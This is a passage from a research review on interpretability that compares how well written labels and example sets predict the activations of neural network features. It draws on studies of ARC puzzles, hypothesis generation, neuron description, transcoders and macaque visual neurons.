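Puzzles made of coloured grids allow a more controlled comparison. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver has to produce the "after" grid for a new "before" grid. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained copies of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same synthetic puzzles. Some copies learned to write a Python program that performs the transformation (induction), and others learned to output the new grid directly (transduction). At test time, the induction models wrote thousands of programs per puzzle, and only those that reproduced all the example pairs counted.

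On 400 validation puzzles, the program writer solved 18.8% and the direct predictor 15.3%. A combination that used the program when one fit the examples, and the direct prediction otherwise, solved 26.5%, because the two models often solved different puzzles. When Li and colleagues retrained both kinds of model from different random starting points, models of the same kind kept solving much the same puzzles, so chance variation in training doesn't explain the difference. In a larger version, the two scored 38% and 43% separately and 56.75% together, close to the human average of 60.2%.

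Programs did better on exact computation and on puzzles that combine several operations. On a second collection, where each puzzle tests one concept, they were strongest on counting. Direct prediction was better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

Some of the programs' success would not carry over to labels, because it depended on writing many programs per puzzle and testing them, while most label writers produce one label and never test it against the exemplars. With a few hundred programs per puzzle instead of 20,000, the program writer's score fell to 14%, compared with about 32% for a scaled-down version of the direct predictor. Even among programs that fit every example, about 9% gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

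Li and colleagues write that the two approaches should not differ so much in theory, because both models would converge with unlimited training data. This matches the argument about ideal observers. The difference between rules and direct prediction arises in learners with limited training and computing power.

*Beyond Either-Or Reasoning* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt, 2025) found the same division within single problems, in tasks such as transforming lists of numbers. In one step, the program writer divided every number by 4 when the right divisor was 3, while the direct predictor gave the correct list. In another, the direct predictor's output was malformed, while the program writer correctly identified a running product. The paper's system uses direct prediction for the first few intermediate results, then lets the program writer continue without that guidance. If this fails, the system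 retries with more directly predicted steps. It outperformed earlier systems on all three kinds of task tested.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that a model generalises beyond its training data only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that generated the data. A fitted approximation, they say, is reliable only near its training data. If they are right, programs do well on precise ARC puzzles because each puzzle has an exact rule behind it.

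Network features usually have no such rule behind them, only weights that training adjusted. A label may state a concept exactly and still match the feature only approximately. Rocha and colleagues' argument therefore gives labels an advantage only for features that closely follow a rule, which some may do.

### Classifying text from hypotheses or from a few examples

Several studies compare written hypotheses with examples on ordinary text classification. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, had a model propose hypotheses, such as that truthful hotel reviews mention weddings or other special occasions. Their method tests each hypothesis on training examples, has the model write new hypotheses from the examples that several hypotheses get wrong, and keeps the hypotheses that predict best. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HypoBench*,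 tested this method and others on seven real-world tasks, with test data from different sources than the training data.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "First draft" means hypotheses written without the cycle of revision.

| Task | Model | Few examples | First draft | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews, Zhou and colleagues | Claude 2.1 | 51.0 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Fake reviews | Mixtral | 56.3 | 60.3 | 68.0 |
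| Fake reviews | GPT-3.5 | 55.0 | 56.0 | 60.7 |
| Headline clicks, Zhou and colleagues | Claude 2.1 | 60.0 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| Headline clicks | Mixtral | 55.3 | 59.7 | 60.3 |
| Headline clicks | GPT-3.5 | 60.0 | 44.0 | 63.7 |
| Average of seven tasks, Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 65.7 | 66.1 | 71.2 |
| Average of seven tasks | Qwen 2.5 72B | 68.9 | 74.5 | 77.8 |
| Average of seven tasks | Llama 3.1 70B | 72.5 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
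| Average of seven tasks | DeepSeek R1 (70B) | 66.9 | 61.6 | 70.0 |

Revised hypotheses predict better than the examples in every row except Llama's, where the two are level. First drafts predict better than the examples in six rows and worse in four, once by 16 points. Most feature labels are first drafts, so the first-draft results are more relevant here. The result also depends on the model. Llama is the best of its group at using examples directly, and its first drafts make its predictions worse.

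The comparison is uneven because Zhou and colleagues gave the observer three examples, while the hypotheses drew on up to 200. They also reported their method's best result across many settings. With 300 test items, each score has a standard error of nearly three points, so the small gains on headlines are weak evidence. The data-processing inequality doesn't apply here because the hypotheses contain evidence that the three examples don't. Some methods also add published research to the data, and *Literature Meets Data* (2024) reports that this gave an average gain of 8.97% over using a few examples.

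On one task, however, three examples worked about as well as hypotheses. Sengupta and colleagues built a system that proposes hypotheses, tests them statistically on a whole dataset and revises them. With GPT-4o as the observer and test data from a new source, their hypotheses identified fake reviews 85.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for three examples. On detecting mental stress in Reddit posts, the hypotheses scored 80.8% and the examples 81.6%. Hypotheses from Zhou and colleagues' method scored only 67.2% on the stress task. With a smaller observer, Qwen3 32B, the examples scored 75.8% on that task and Sengupta and colleagues' hypotheses 70.6%.

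The signs of stress may be harder to state as a rule than the signs of a fake review, which would fit Li and colleagues' finding about perceptual judgements. The examples may also have helped by showing how much distress counts as stress in that dataset. Without examples or hypotheses, GPT-4o scored 68.2%.

Rules and examples can also work together. On fake reviews, Zhou and colleagues got their best results by giving the model each hypothesis along with training examples that the hypothesis had classified correctly. The model picked the hypothesis whose examples most resembled the new review, then applied it.

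### Two invented features

A feature might fire on the second closing bracket of a nested pair, as at the end of "(a (b) c)", but never in "(a) b (c)", where neither pair is inside the other. An observer with the right label can predict this by counting, adding one at each opening bracket and subtracting one at each closing bracket. The feature fires when the count returns to 0 after reaching 2. The count goes 1, 2, 1, 0 in the first string and 1, 0, 1, 0 in the second, so the feature fires only in the first. This method works for a string of any length.

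Suppose a simulator has "(a (b) c)" as an activating exemplar and compares strings character by character. Four single-character edits turn this exemplar into "(a) b (c)", on which the feature doesn't fire. The feature does fire on "(see the (old) note)", but that string is eleven characters longer than the exemplar, so it is at least eleven edits away. The simulator therefore wrongly ranks "(a) b (c)" as more likely to activate the feature. A strong language model could work out the counting rule from exemplars, but it would need non-activating ones that exclude simpler rules such as "the last bracket in the passage". A label also needs precise wording, since "the second closing bracket" without the word "nested" would also fit "(a) b (c)".

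The label could still predict worse than the exemplars if the network miscounts in long passages. Exemplars that include such errors would show this, but the label would include it only if its writer had noticed.

The second feature fires on a tone of polite reluctance. The examples that activate it are "I suppose I could come in on Saturday", "Of course, if you think it's best" and "I'm sure I can move my leave". The examples that don't are "I'd love to come in on Saturday", "No, I won't move my leave" and "The office opens at nine". The held-out item is "Happy to do it, if nobody else is free".

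Suppose distance measures tone, and the new item is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 from the activating exemplars and 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4 from the others. With $c = 2$, the summed similarities are 1.30 and 0.36, and the generalized context model predicts that the feature fires with probability $1.30/1.66 = 0.78$. If distance measured topic instead, all six distances might be about the same, since every exemplar concerns work, and the prediction would be close to 0.5. So the simulator predicts well only if its distance measure already captures tone.

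An observer with the label "polite reluctance" would probably get this item right as well. It would have more trouble with "Thank you for asking, but I'm afraid I can't", which fits the label because it is polite and unwilling. In all three activating exemplars, the speaker gives in, so an observer that has read them has a reason to predict that the feature won't activate. A longer label could specify that the speaker agrees while hinting at a wish not to, but only if its writer noticed that this matters. People may not be able to state everything they use in such judgements. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that people have a working model of deceptive language that they cannot articulate when asked directly.

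### What labels are good for besides prediction

Even where exemplars predict better, researchers have reasons to want labels, such as search. Someone looking for features related to flattery among a million can search the labels for "flattery", a word that rarely appears in passages that flatter someone. Labels are also much shorter than sets of excerpts, so searching them takes less computation.

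A label also commits its writer to predictions about inputs nobody has looked at yet, so others can test and dispute it. Sengupta and colleagues could refute the rule about unanimous consent because it was written down, and they did so by testing a rival explanation, the majority party. Zhou and colleagues found that one of their hypotheses conflicted with earlier research on fake reviews. The earlier research had linked the word "future" to deceptive reviews, while the hypothesis treated mentions of future travel plans as a sign of honesty. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the word may come from complaints about never staying at the hotel again. A simulator working from exemplars might make the same predictions, but critics would have no stated rule to dispute.

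A person can correct a label by editing it, for example by changing "belt" to "the expression 'under someone's belt'". *Verbalized Machine Learning* (Xiao, Bamler and colleagues, 2024) bases a learning method on this idea. The only adjustable part of its language model is a written description. A second language model rewrites the description after seeing the first one's errors and explains each change. A person can also add prior knowledge as an ordinary sentence.

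Models can also use labels written by other models, with some loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues had each of their four models use hypotheses from the other three. When Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek used one another's hypotheses, their accuracy was on average 3.4 points lower than that of the model that wrote them. GPT-4o mini scored between 64.7% and 66.1% with the other models' hypotheses, about the same as the 65.7% it reached from a few examples. Llama scored 68.3% with Qwen's hypotheses and 72.5% from examples.

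In *Literature Meets Data*, people who received the hypotheses became 7.44% more accurate at detecting deception and 14.19% more accurate at recognising AI-written text.

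## What a one-sentence label leaves out

When an observer predicts a feature's activations better from examples than from a label written from them, as Gu and colleagues found in all eight of their image settings, the label has lost something useful. Even an ideal observer could do no better with the label than with the examples, so a gap alone reveals little about the feature. The writer may have missed a pattern that a few words would have covered, the sentence may have been too short for everything the writer noticed, or the observer may have misunderstood it. If better writing, a longer label and a better observer all fail to close the gap, the feature may respond to something that is hard to put into words.

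### Splitting the gap into four parts

Researchers could separate these losses by improving the label one step at a time and scoring each version on the same held-out items. Let $L_1$ be the first label the writer produces, $L_k$ the best of $k$ labels of the same length, and $L_k^{+}$ the best of $k$ longer ones. Write $Q$ for the score with the original reader and $Q'$ for the score with a better one. The example-label gap is then the sum of four differences:

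$$G = \underbrace{Q(L_k)-Q(L_1)}_{\text{search}} + \underbrace{Q(L_k^{+})-Q(L_k)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{Q'(L_k^{+})-Q(L_k^{+})}_{\text{reading}} + \underbrace{Q(E)-Q'(L_k^{+})}_{\text{remainder}}$$

Suppose an observer gets 75% of the items right from the exemplars and 62% from the first label. The best of 50 one-sentence labels scores 66%, the best of 50 paragraphs scores 70%, and a stronger reader gets 72% from the same paragraph. Searching for a better label then closes 4 points of the 13-point gap, using a paragraph closes another 4, and using a stronger reader closes 2, which leaves 3.

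The size of each part depends on the order of the steps, since a longer label may help only a reader who can follow it. A stronger reader may also learn more from the examples. If it scores 80% from the examples in this case, its remainder is 8 points instead of 3.

If researchers choose the best of several labels by testing them on extra inputs, the chosen label reflects information that the exemplar-conditioned simulator was not given. They can avoid this by withholding a few exemplars from the label writer, choosing the label that best predicts activations on those exemplars, and giving the simulator the whole set.

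There seems to be no published study that takes all these steps on the same features, but several studies bear on one step each.

### Patterns the writer could have stated

The best evidence on search comes from the research lab Transluce. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 neurons of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, a writer model read 10 to 20 strongly activating excerpts and wrote a label, repeating this many times with slightly different prompts. A second model served as the reader, and the researchers kept the label with the highest correlation score on other excerpts.

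For one neuron, the excerpts contained "ABLE", "NOTABUG" and the Italian word "stabilito". Of five candidate labels, one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, and one about particular capital letters scored 0.28. The other three, about technical terms, official documentation and mentions of stability, scored 0.08 or less. Anyone who asked for only one label would probably have concluded that the neuron was hard to describe.

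Across 2,000 neurons, the average score of the best label rose with the number of candidates $k$ along a power law that levels off. Such a curve has the form

$$S(k) = S_\infty - a\,k^{-b}.$$

For example, if $S_\infty = 0.60$, $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.5$, one label scores 0.40 on average, the best of four 0.50, the best of 25 0.56 and the best of 100 0.58. Choi and colleagues fitted their curve to the scores for up to 25 candidates, and it correctly predicted the scores for up to 50. Researchers could therefore use a modest number of labels to estimate the search loss, which is the difference between $S_\infty$ and the average score of a single label.

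But $S_\infty$ depends on the writer. When Choi and colleagues trained the writer on its own best labels, the new version levelled off at a higher score, and the original would have needed about 150 candidates to match the new one's best of 50. A plateau therefore shows the limit of one writer, and another may produce better labels. Puri and colleagues also got better labels from stronger writers, and from using 50 examples instead of 15.

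Having people write the labels doesn't reliably solve this problem. Choi and colleagues had an expert label 100 neurons from the same excerpts that the writer model saw. The expert spent about 3.6 minutes per neuron and could test each label with the reader and revise it. The expert's labels scored 0.55 on average, while the best of the model's 25 candidates scored 0.61.

Labeling methods sometimes seem to miss an obvious label. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a label that Choi and colleagues' approach produced for a neuron that fires on the names of certain American cities. The label lists Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono, and adds that the name often follows a mention of a university or a state. The NeuronScope method gave three labels for the same neuron: the word "Rolla", cities known for notable institutions, and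 any town anywhere in the world. All eight cities are college towns, but none of the labels uses that phrase. Nobody has tested whether "names of American college towns" would predict the neuron better, but it is shorter than the list of cities.

Label writers also tend to name a concept when the feature responds to a particular word. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, looked at labels on Neuronpedia, a public site that lists autoencoder features. One feature was labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the token that activated it most was "forever" in every example they inspected. Another, labelled "energetic social activities and atmospheres", responded most to the word "lively", including in passages about debates and music. A reader with the first label would expect the feature to fire on "eternal" and "permanent" too. The examples give no evidence that it does,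 but they show only the strongest activations, so it may fire weakly on those words.

Meng and colleagues trained a language model to write a label without seeing any examples, by inserting the feature's direction into the model's internal state. For these two features it wrote "forever", which corrects the first label, and "lively atmosphere", which only partly corrects the second. They chose these cases to show differences, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. A label from this method would not count as evidence-matched, because it draws on information about the feature that the examples don't contain. It can still help measure the search loss, because if "forever" predicts better than the label written from examples, a better label was available.

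Generating more candidate labels helps only if the test scores them differently. A set of 50 labels for this feature would probably include "forever". Choi and colleagues scored each label on 20 strongly activating excerpts and 5 random ones. Few of those would include "eternal" or "permanent", so "forever" and a broader label about permanence would score about the same. Separating them requires matched negatives, such as sentences about eternal love that don't contain the word "forever".

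### Several meanings in one sentence

Suppose a feature fires in three unrelated contexts. Recipes account for 60% of its activations, chess commentary for 30% and shipping forecasts for 10%. In a forced choice between an activating example and an unrelated item, a reader whose label names only recipes would be right on all of the recipe examples and guess on the rest. They would still score $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 80\%$ on average, even though the label leaves out two of the three contexts.

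Examples lose information too. If the observer sees ten activating examples drawn at random, the chance that none is a shipping forecast is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The chance of missing chess is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. If one example is enough for the observer to recognise a context, ten examples cover on average

$$1 - \left(0.6 \times 0.4^{10} + 0.3 \times 0.7^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.9^{10}\right) \approx 96\%$$

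of the feature's activations. It would take 29 examples to bring the chance of missing the rarest context below 5%. And if recipes activate the feature most strongly, the ten top examples may all be recipes. The examples and the label would then both miss 40% of the cases, and the example-label gap would be zero.

With random examples, most of the difference between 96% and 60% comes from limiting the label's length, because a longer label could list every context in the examples. Liu and colleagues try to write such lists. One model writes a broad description of the texts that activate a neuron, and another splits it into single conditions. A program groups similar conditions, and another model rewrites one description from each group for up to five rounds, keeping the version that predicts activations best.

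One method, applied to neurons in four layers each of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, found about five meanings per neuron in Llama and between two and two and a half in the other two models. OpenAI's older labels each allow for only one meaning, so they miss any others. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a GPT-2 XL neuron that was thought to have a single meaning but responded to quantities and time periods, to personal experiences and opinions, and to indefinite articles.

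The rewriting rounds raised the correlation between predicted and true activations by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. The main comparison is between the same lists before and after rewriting, so it shows the gain from search, not how much better a list predicts than a single sentence. The number of meanings also depends on the grouping step. For one Llama neuron, the broad description began with words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but the final list of six contains only code symbols, comments, and faulty or unfinished code. The arithmetic words probably disappeared during grouping. Two of the six entries, the "#" sign that starts a Python comment and the first character of a comment line, seem nearly the same.

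A label can also be too short to separate a feature from similar ones. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed labels that people had written for 722 features of two small language models. The labels averaged three words, and there were only 235 different ones; 101 features had the label "plural nouns". Identifying one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722 = 9.5$ bits of information, and the labels supply 6.65 bits on average. The uncertainty left after reading a label is therefore 2.85 bits on average, equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

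The people who wrote the labels often knew more than the labels included. Some added notes to the "plural nouns" features, for example that one fires in algebra and another in several languages. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had notes with words like "mostly" or "except". Still, a shared label doesn't hurt prediction if the features fire on the same inputs. Many of the 101 features are in different layers or models and may fire on the same inputs.

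McCann proposes a test of whether a label distinguishes a feature from a similar one. Given one text on which only the first feature fires and another on which only the second fires, a reader with the first feature's label must say which text activates that feature. A label that describes both features equally well would score about 50%. McCann has not run the test. A reader could also take it with the first feature's examples instead of its label, and a higher score from examples would show that they contain distinctions the short labels leave out.

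Labels need a length limit, because a long enough label for a text feature could quote the examples. Its reader would then have the same evidence as the exemplar-conditioned simulator, and the gap between them would close even though nobody had described the feature. A limit of 100 tokens, for example, would force the writer to summarise ten excerpts instead of quoting them. Any figure for what a label leaves out should therefore be reported with the length limit.

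### Readers led astray by the wording

In Choi and colleagues' results, the scores depended far more on the reader than on the writer of the labels. With a reader that they had trained on this task, their model's labels for the 100 test neurons scored 0.61 on average, and the expert's labels scored 0.55. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that followed written instructions but had not been trained on the task, the same labels scored 0.38 and 0.34.

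Part of that difference may not come from understanding the words. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained reader can learn links between labels and activations that no person would see. For example, it might learn that labels of a certain style go with neurons that fire on the first word of a phrase. A fair comparison of examples with labels would have to train a reader on examples in the same way, or the training would favour the label.

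Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, studied how people misread labels and designed a notation for writing them. Its three basic parts stand for an exact string, any form of a word, or any member of a category, and writers can put these parts in sequence or restrict them to a context. The median label in this notation had 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for two common ways of writing labels in ordinary English. Models predicted feature activations about equally well from all three kinds of label.

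Their user study tested 24 AI experts on 12 features of GPT-2 Small. Given a label, each participant wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation of the near miss, so participants had to know both what activates the feature and what similar text does not. They did at least as well with the notation as with ordinary English on 9 of the 12 features.

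One feature fired on forms of the phrase "expected to". Its English label also said that the phrase often indicates anticipation of future events. One participant offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, because nobody in the sentence anticipates anything. The sentence activated the feature strongly. The structured label was just any form of "expect" followed by "to". Another feature fired on times followed by "p.m.", and its English label was "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format". One participant took this to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.". Everyone who read the structured label included it.

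In both cases the English label contained the right answer, but the extra words misled the reader. A longer label can therefore reduce the length loss while increasing the reading loss, which is one reason to measure the two separately.

Short labels can also mislead. Another feature fired on days of the week inside full sentences. Its structured label was only the category "days of the week", and many participants wrote "Monday" by itself, which barely activated the feature. Participants who saw the English label, "days of the week indicating specific events", wrote longer phrases that activated it more strongly. Similarly, the category "musician" is misleading for a feature that fires on names such as Taylor Swift, because it suggests that the word "guitarist" would also activate it.

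The study is small, and Boggust and colleagues chose features with accurate labels of both kinds, so it shows how readers go wrong but not how often. A researcher could measure the reading loss for a feature by giving the same label to several readers. If some predict well and others don't, the label contained enough information and the weaker readers failed to use it.

### Strength and boundaries

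A label usually describes what activates a feature, but not how strongly or where the activation stops. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, measured how much this matters by putting predictions from labels back into a working model. They trained a transcoder to replace the main computation in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The transcoder has 32,768 features, exactly 32 of which are active on any token. If a reader could predict the active features from their labels, the model should keep working when those predictions replace the real activations.

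A model wrote a one-sentence label for each feature in the usual way. For each piece of text, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model used each label to estimate how active the feature was on the last token. The estimates were far too high, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled each feature's predictions to match the distribution of its real activations. They then kept the 32 highest predictions for each text and ran the rest of Pythia on the result. This took about 327 million predictions for 10,000 texts.

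With the transcoder's real activations, Pythia predicted the next token about as well as an early version of itself that had seen 25% of its training data. With activations predicted from labels, it did about as well as a version that had seen 10% to 15%. Setting the layer's output to zero hurt its predictions about as much, so for next-token prediction, the 32,768 labels were hardly better than no information.

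The main problem was false alarms. Specificity, the share of inactive features that the reader correctly marks as inactive, was about 80%. Each token has 32,736 inactive features and only 32 active ones, so this specificity means more than 6,500 false alarms per token. Even at 99%, there would be about 330, ten times the number of active features. The rescaling removed many false alarms but also set some correct predictions to zero.

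An ordinary label test would hide much of this problem. If half the test items activate the feature, a reader that correctly classifies 80% of the activating items and 80% of the others scores 80%. In the real network, where features are active much less often, more than 99% of the same reader's predictions that a feature is active would be wrong.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that the labels are not specific enough and suggest writing them from pairs of very similar features. Their result does not isolate the effect of the label, because each label was written in a single attempt and limited to one sentence, the reader was fairly weak, and no reader was given examples for comparison. A simulator given examples instead of a label would also have to predict activations for the same 32,736 inactive features, and it might do no better without many matched negatives among its examples.

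### When short descriptions seem to be enough

Evidence from neuroscience suggests that words can capture much of what a neuron responds to. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes 438 neurons in macaque V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, and 205 in V4, a middle stage. The researchers used a "digital twin" rather than showing the animals new pictures. The twin is a neural network trained on recordings to predict how each neuron responds to any image, and they kept only the neurons that it predicted well. The twin's output for a neuron is therefore a feature in the sense used here.

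1. The twin ranked 1.2 million photographs by how strongly they would drive each neuron.
2. Gemini 3.0 Pro had written a detailed caption for each photograph, and it now condensed the captions of the top 15 into a short description of what drives the neuron. It did the same for the bottom 15 if the neuron was active enough at rest for an image to suppress it.
3. An image generator drew new pictures from the description.
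4. A program shifted, rotated and resized each picture to find the version that the neuron would respond to most, according to the twin.

In both V1 and V4, the best new picture drove 96.1% of the neurons harder than 95% of photographs do. Random photographs that were shifted and resized in the same way did so for 8.1% of the neurons in V1 and 8.8% in V4. Pictures made from descriptions of what suppresses a neuron pushed 97.6% of neurons in V4 below the 5th percentile. In V1 they did so for only 56.6%, compared with 23.5% for random photographs.

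So for most of these neurons, a short description is enough to generate an image that produces an extreme response. This is a weaker result than predicting a neuron's responses in general. Lad and colleagues say that responses to the new images reach the same extreme range as responses to the original photographs, but not necessarily the same level. They also note that the caption writer, the image generator and the twin all learned from similar photographs, which may inflate the results.

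Their test also counts only the best picture, so it hardly penalises a description that is too broad. The label "lasting, enduring, eternal states" would pass an equivalent test on text, because a model that wrote enough sentences about lasting states would eventually use the word "forever". The test shows that the description covers something that activates the neuron, but not that everything it covers does. A reader would need a narrower description to predict which of two similar photographs activates the neuron more.

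Another of their analyses does show that the descriptions lose information. For every pair of neurons, they measured how similar the two were, first by neural responses to their top photographs and then by the text of their descriptions. The two measures had a correlation of 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1. Replacing the descriptions with a vision model's representation of the photographs raised the correlation to 0.52 in V4 and 0.62 in V1, so the descriptions left out much more of what distinguishes neurons in V1 than in V4.

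V1 neurons respond to edges at particular angles and stripes of a particular width. A label can describe these exactly by using numbers, as in "black and white stripes at 37 degrees", but an image generator may not draw the stripes at that angle. Part of the apparent remainder in V1 may therefore be a reading loss. Lad and colleagues consider this among other possibilities. One is that a V1 neuron may have many unrelated ways of being suppressed that don't fit into one description, which would be a length loss. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

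Any remainder is an upper limit on what words can't convey, because an untried label or a reader not yet built might still reduce it.

### Text that identifies an activation without explaining it

Even if a label predicted a feature as well as the examples do, it might be a poor explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this argument about a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of a language model turns all the neuron activations in a layer into a few fragments of English, and another copy turns the English back into activations. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals, which is a lot for so little text.

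Šekrst and Geld object that the reward depends only on how well the text identifies the internal state. Their example is a text to the effect that the state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the part about those words to rebuild the numbers. If so, removing the part about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

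Šekrst and Geld support this with an experiment by the Anthropic researchers themselves, which removed single claims about the input from the texts. Removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but removing a false claim close to the topic worsened it more than removing an unrelated false one. They take this to mean that the score rewards wording that produces numbers close to the right ones, and that true claims do well mostly because they tend to produce the closest numbers. The trends were noisy, and the experiment didn't include claims about what the model was doing, which worry Šekrst and Geld most.

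The Anthropic researchers also have evidence that the words point to states that affect the output. When Claude was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the text described a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", converted both versions back into numbers, and pushed the model's state in the direction of the difference between them. About half the time, Claude then ended the line with "mouse". Šekrst and Geld accept that the words point to such states, but reply that the reconstruction score can't show this and that it took an intervention on the model to find out.

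The objection carries over to feature labels, because a prediction score also measures only how well someone can tell when a feature fires. The label "Fires on the word 'forever'" could predict a feature's activations perfectly without showing whether the network uses the feature to recognise promises, song lyrics or exaggeration. Predicting from examples doesn't show this either. Finding out would require changing the feature's activation and observing how the network's behaviour changes.

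## Features that can be recognised but not named

If observers still predict a feature's activations better from examples than from a label after researchers have improved both the label and its reader, the observers may be recognising something that nobody has words for. A gap alone doesn't establish this, because each combination of good or bad performance with the examples and with the label has more than one possible cause.

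### Four results for one feature

The table assumes an evidence-matched comparison with the same observer and held-out items. No published study seems to sort real features this way, so the last column gives cases that would probably produce each result.

| From examples | From the label | What it suggests | A likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | A short label covers what the observer recognises | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
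| Good | Poor | The label left something out, or no short label fits | A feature for one shade of polite reluctance, labelled "politeness" |
| Poor | Good | The writer found a rule that the observer missed | The second closing bracket of a nested pair |
| Poor | Poor | The feature is incoherent, or its pattern escaped both | A feature with twenty unrelated triggers |

Scores vary continuously, so any cutoff between good and poor is arbitrary. A feature's row can also depend on the observer, since a weak model fails on many features that people find easy.

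Observers can miss even very simple rules. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) wrote 29 kinds of rule about strings of five words, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". They wrote each rule as a sentence first, so each has a correct one-sentence statement. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, read strings marked true or false and then classified a new one. It was right more than 90% of the time on only 5 of the 29 kinds. Varying the number of examples between 2 and 128 made no significant difference, and neither did asking it to reason first.

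Failure from both examples and label is the least informative result, because the feature, the examples or the observer could be to blame.

### From a gap to a missing name

To conclude from good predictions with examples and poor ones with a label that a feature has no name, a researcher needs four premises:

1. The gap is real.
2. The label was the best that anyone could have written.
3. The reader of the label was not at fault.
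4. The observer with the examples was not using a rule that it could have stated.

Chance can make the first premise false for many features. Gu and colleagues tested each feature on five pairs of images. If examples and labels each led to the right answer 65% of the time, and the answers were independent, the observer would still get at least four pairs right from the examples and at most two from the label for about 10% of features. In a set of 1,000, about 100 features would therefore look recognisable but not nameable by chance. With fifty pairs per feature, a gap of that size would almost never arise by chance. Striking cases picked from a large benchmark therefore need to be tested again on new items.

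An observer can also score above chance from examples without learning what activates the feature. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, reran Zimmermann and colleagues' forced-choice test on two image models, but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the feature's range, which carry little or no information about it. Participants should have fallen to chance, 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on the other. Colin and colleagues think participants were ruling out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating ones. Someone who succeeds this way cannot name the feature because they have learned only what does not activate it strongly.

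On the second premise, an untried label might always do better, and even experts may describe their own skill badly. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, used real maths tutoring conversations in which a child makes a mistake and both a novice and an expert tutor suggest a reply. An earlier team had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their accounts into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to write its own guide to how the experts think. GPT-4o then used each guide to reply to 122 new mistakes, and graded the replies from 0 to 10. The guide from the interviews raised the average grade by 0.47 points over having no guide, and GPT-4o's guide raised it by 0.72. People with no experience of tutoring maths also wrote better replies with GPT-4o's guide than with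 the interview guide, by about half a point.

The grades measure how good a reply is, and GPT-4o's replies with its own guide got higher grades than the experts' replies. So its guide may not describe the rule the experts were following. But a guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the conversations did no better than the experts' guide, so the conversations must have contained something useful that the experts left out of theirs.

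Researchers could test the third premise on Sherburn and colleagues' artificial rules by giving the reader the correct statement of each rule and measuring how far its score falls short of perfect. If the reader misclassifies strings even when the label is exactly right, its failure to predict a feature from a label is weak evidence that the feature has no name.

### Observers that follow rules they can't state

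If the observer was following a rule it could have stated, that rule is a label, so the feature can be named. The obvious test is to ask the observer to state its rule.

Sherburn and colleagues found that GPT-3 could learn to apply rules that it mostly could not state. They trained it further on strings marked by whether they fit a rule, including strings altered to expose a model that had learned the wrong rule. It then classified more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for ten kinds of rule. When they showed it the examples again and asked it to state the rule, none of its 200 attempts matched its own behaviour. After extra training on correct explanations, it still scored 0% on seven of the ten kinds and above 15% on only one. Even when it only had to choose between the right statement and a wrong one, it beat chance on only about half of the kinds.

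An observer can reliably recognise members of a category without being able to name it, even when the category is simple enough for a seven-year-old to name. GPT-4 did much better at stating the rules, getting 72% right for the three kinds it classified best. Sherburn and colleagues finished most of this work by June 2023, so it shows that a gap between recognising and naming can occur, but it is weak evidence of how often one occurs in current models.

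In later tests, the rules that models could state mostly matched their behaviour. Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, gave two OpenAI models short paragraphs with invented nouns. Some nouns formed their plural with "-ka" and others had irregular endings. The models then filled in plurals for new nouns and explained their choices. The reasoning model o3-mini used "-ka" for 76% of the new nouns in one version of the language and 57% in the other, and it identified "-ka" as the regular ending in 10 and 7 of its 15 runs, respectively. GPT-4o used "-ka" much less often (42% and 5%) and never identified it as the regular ending.

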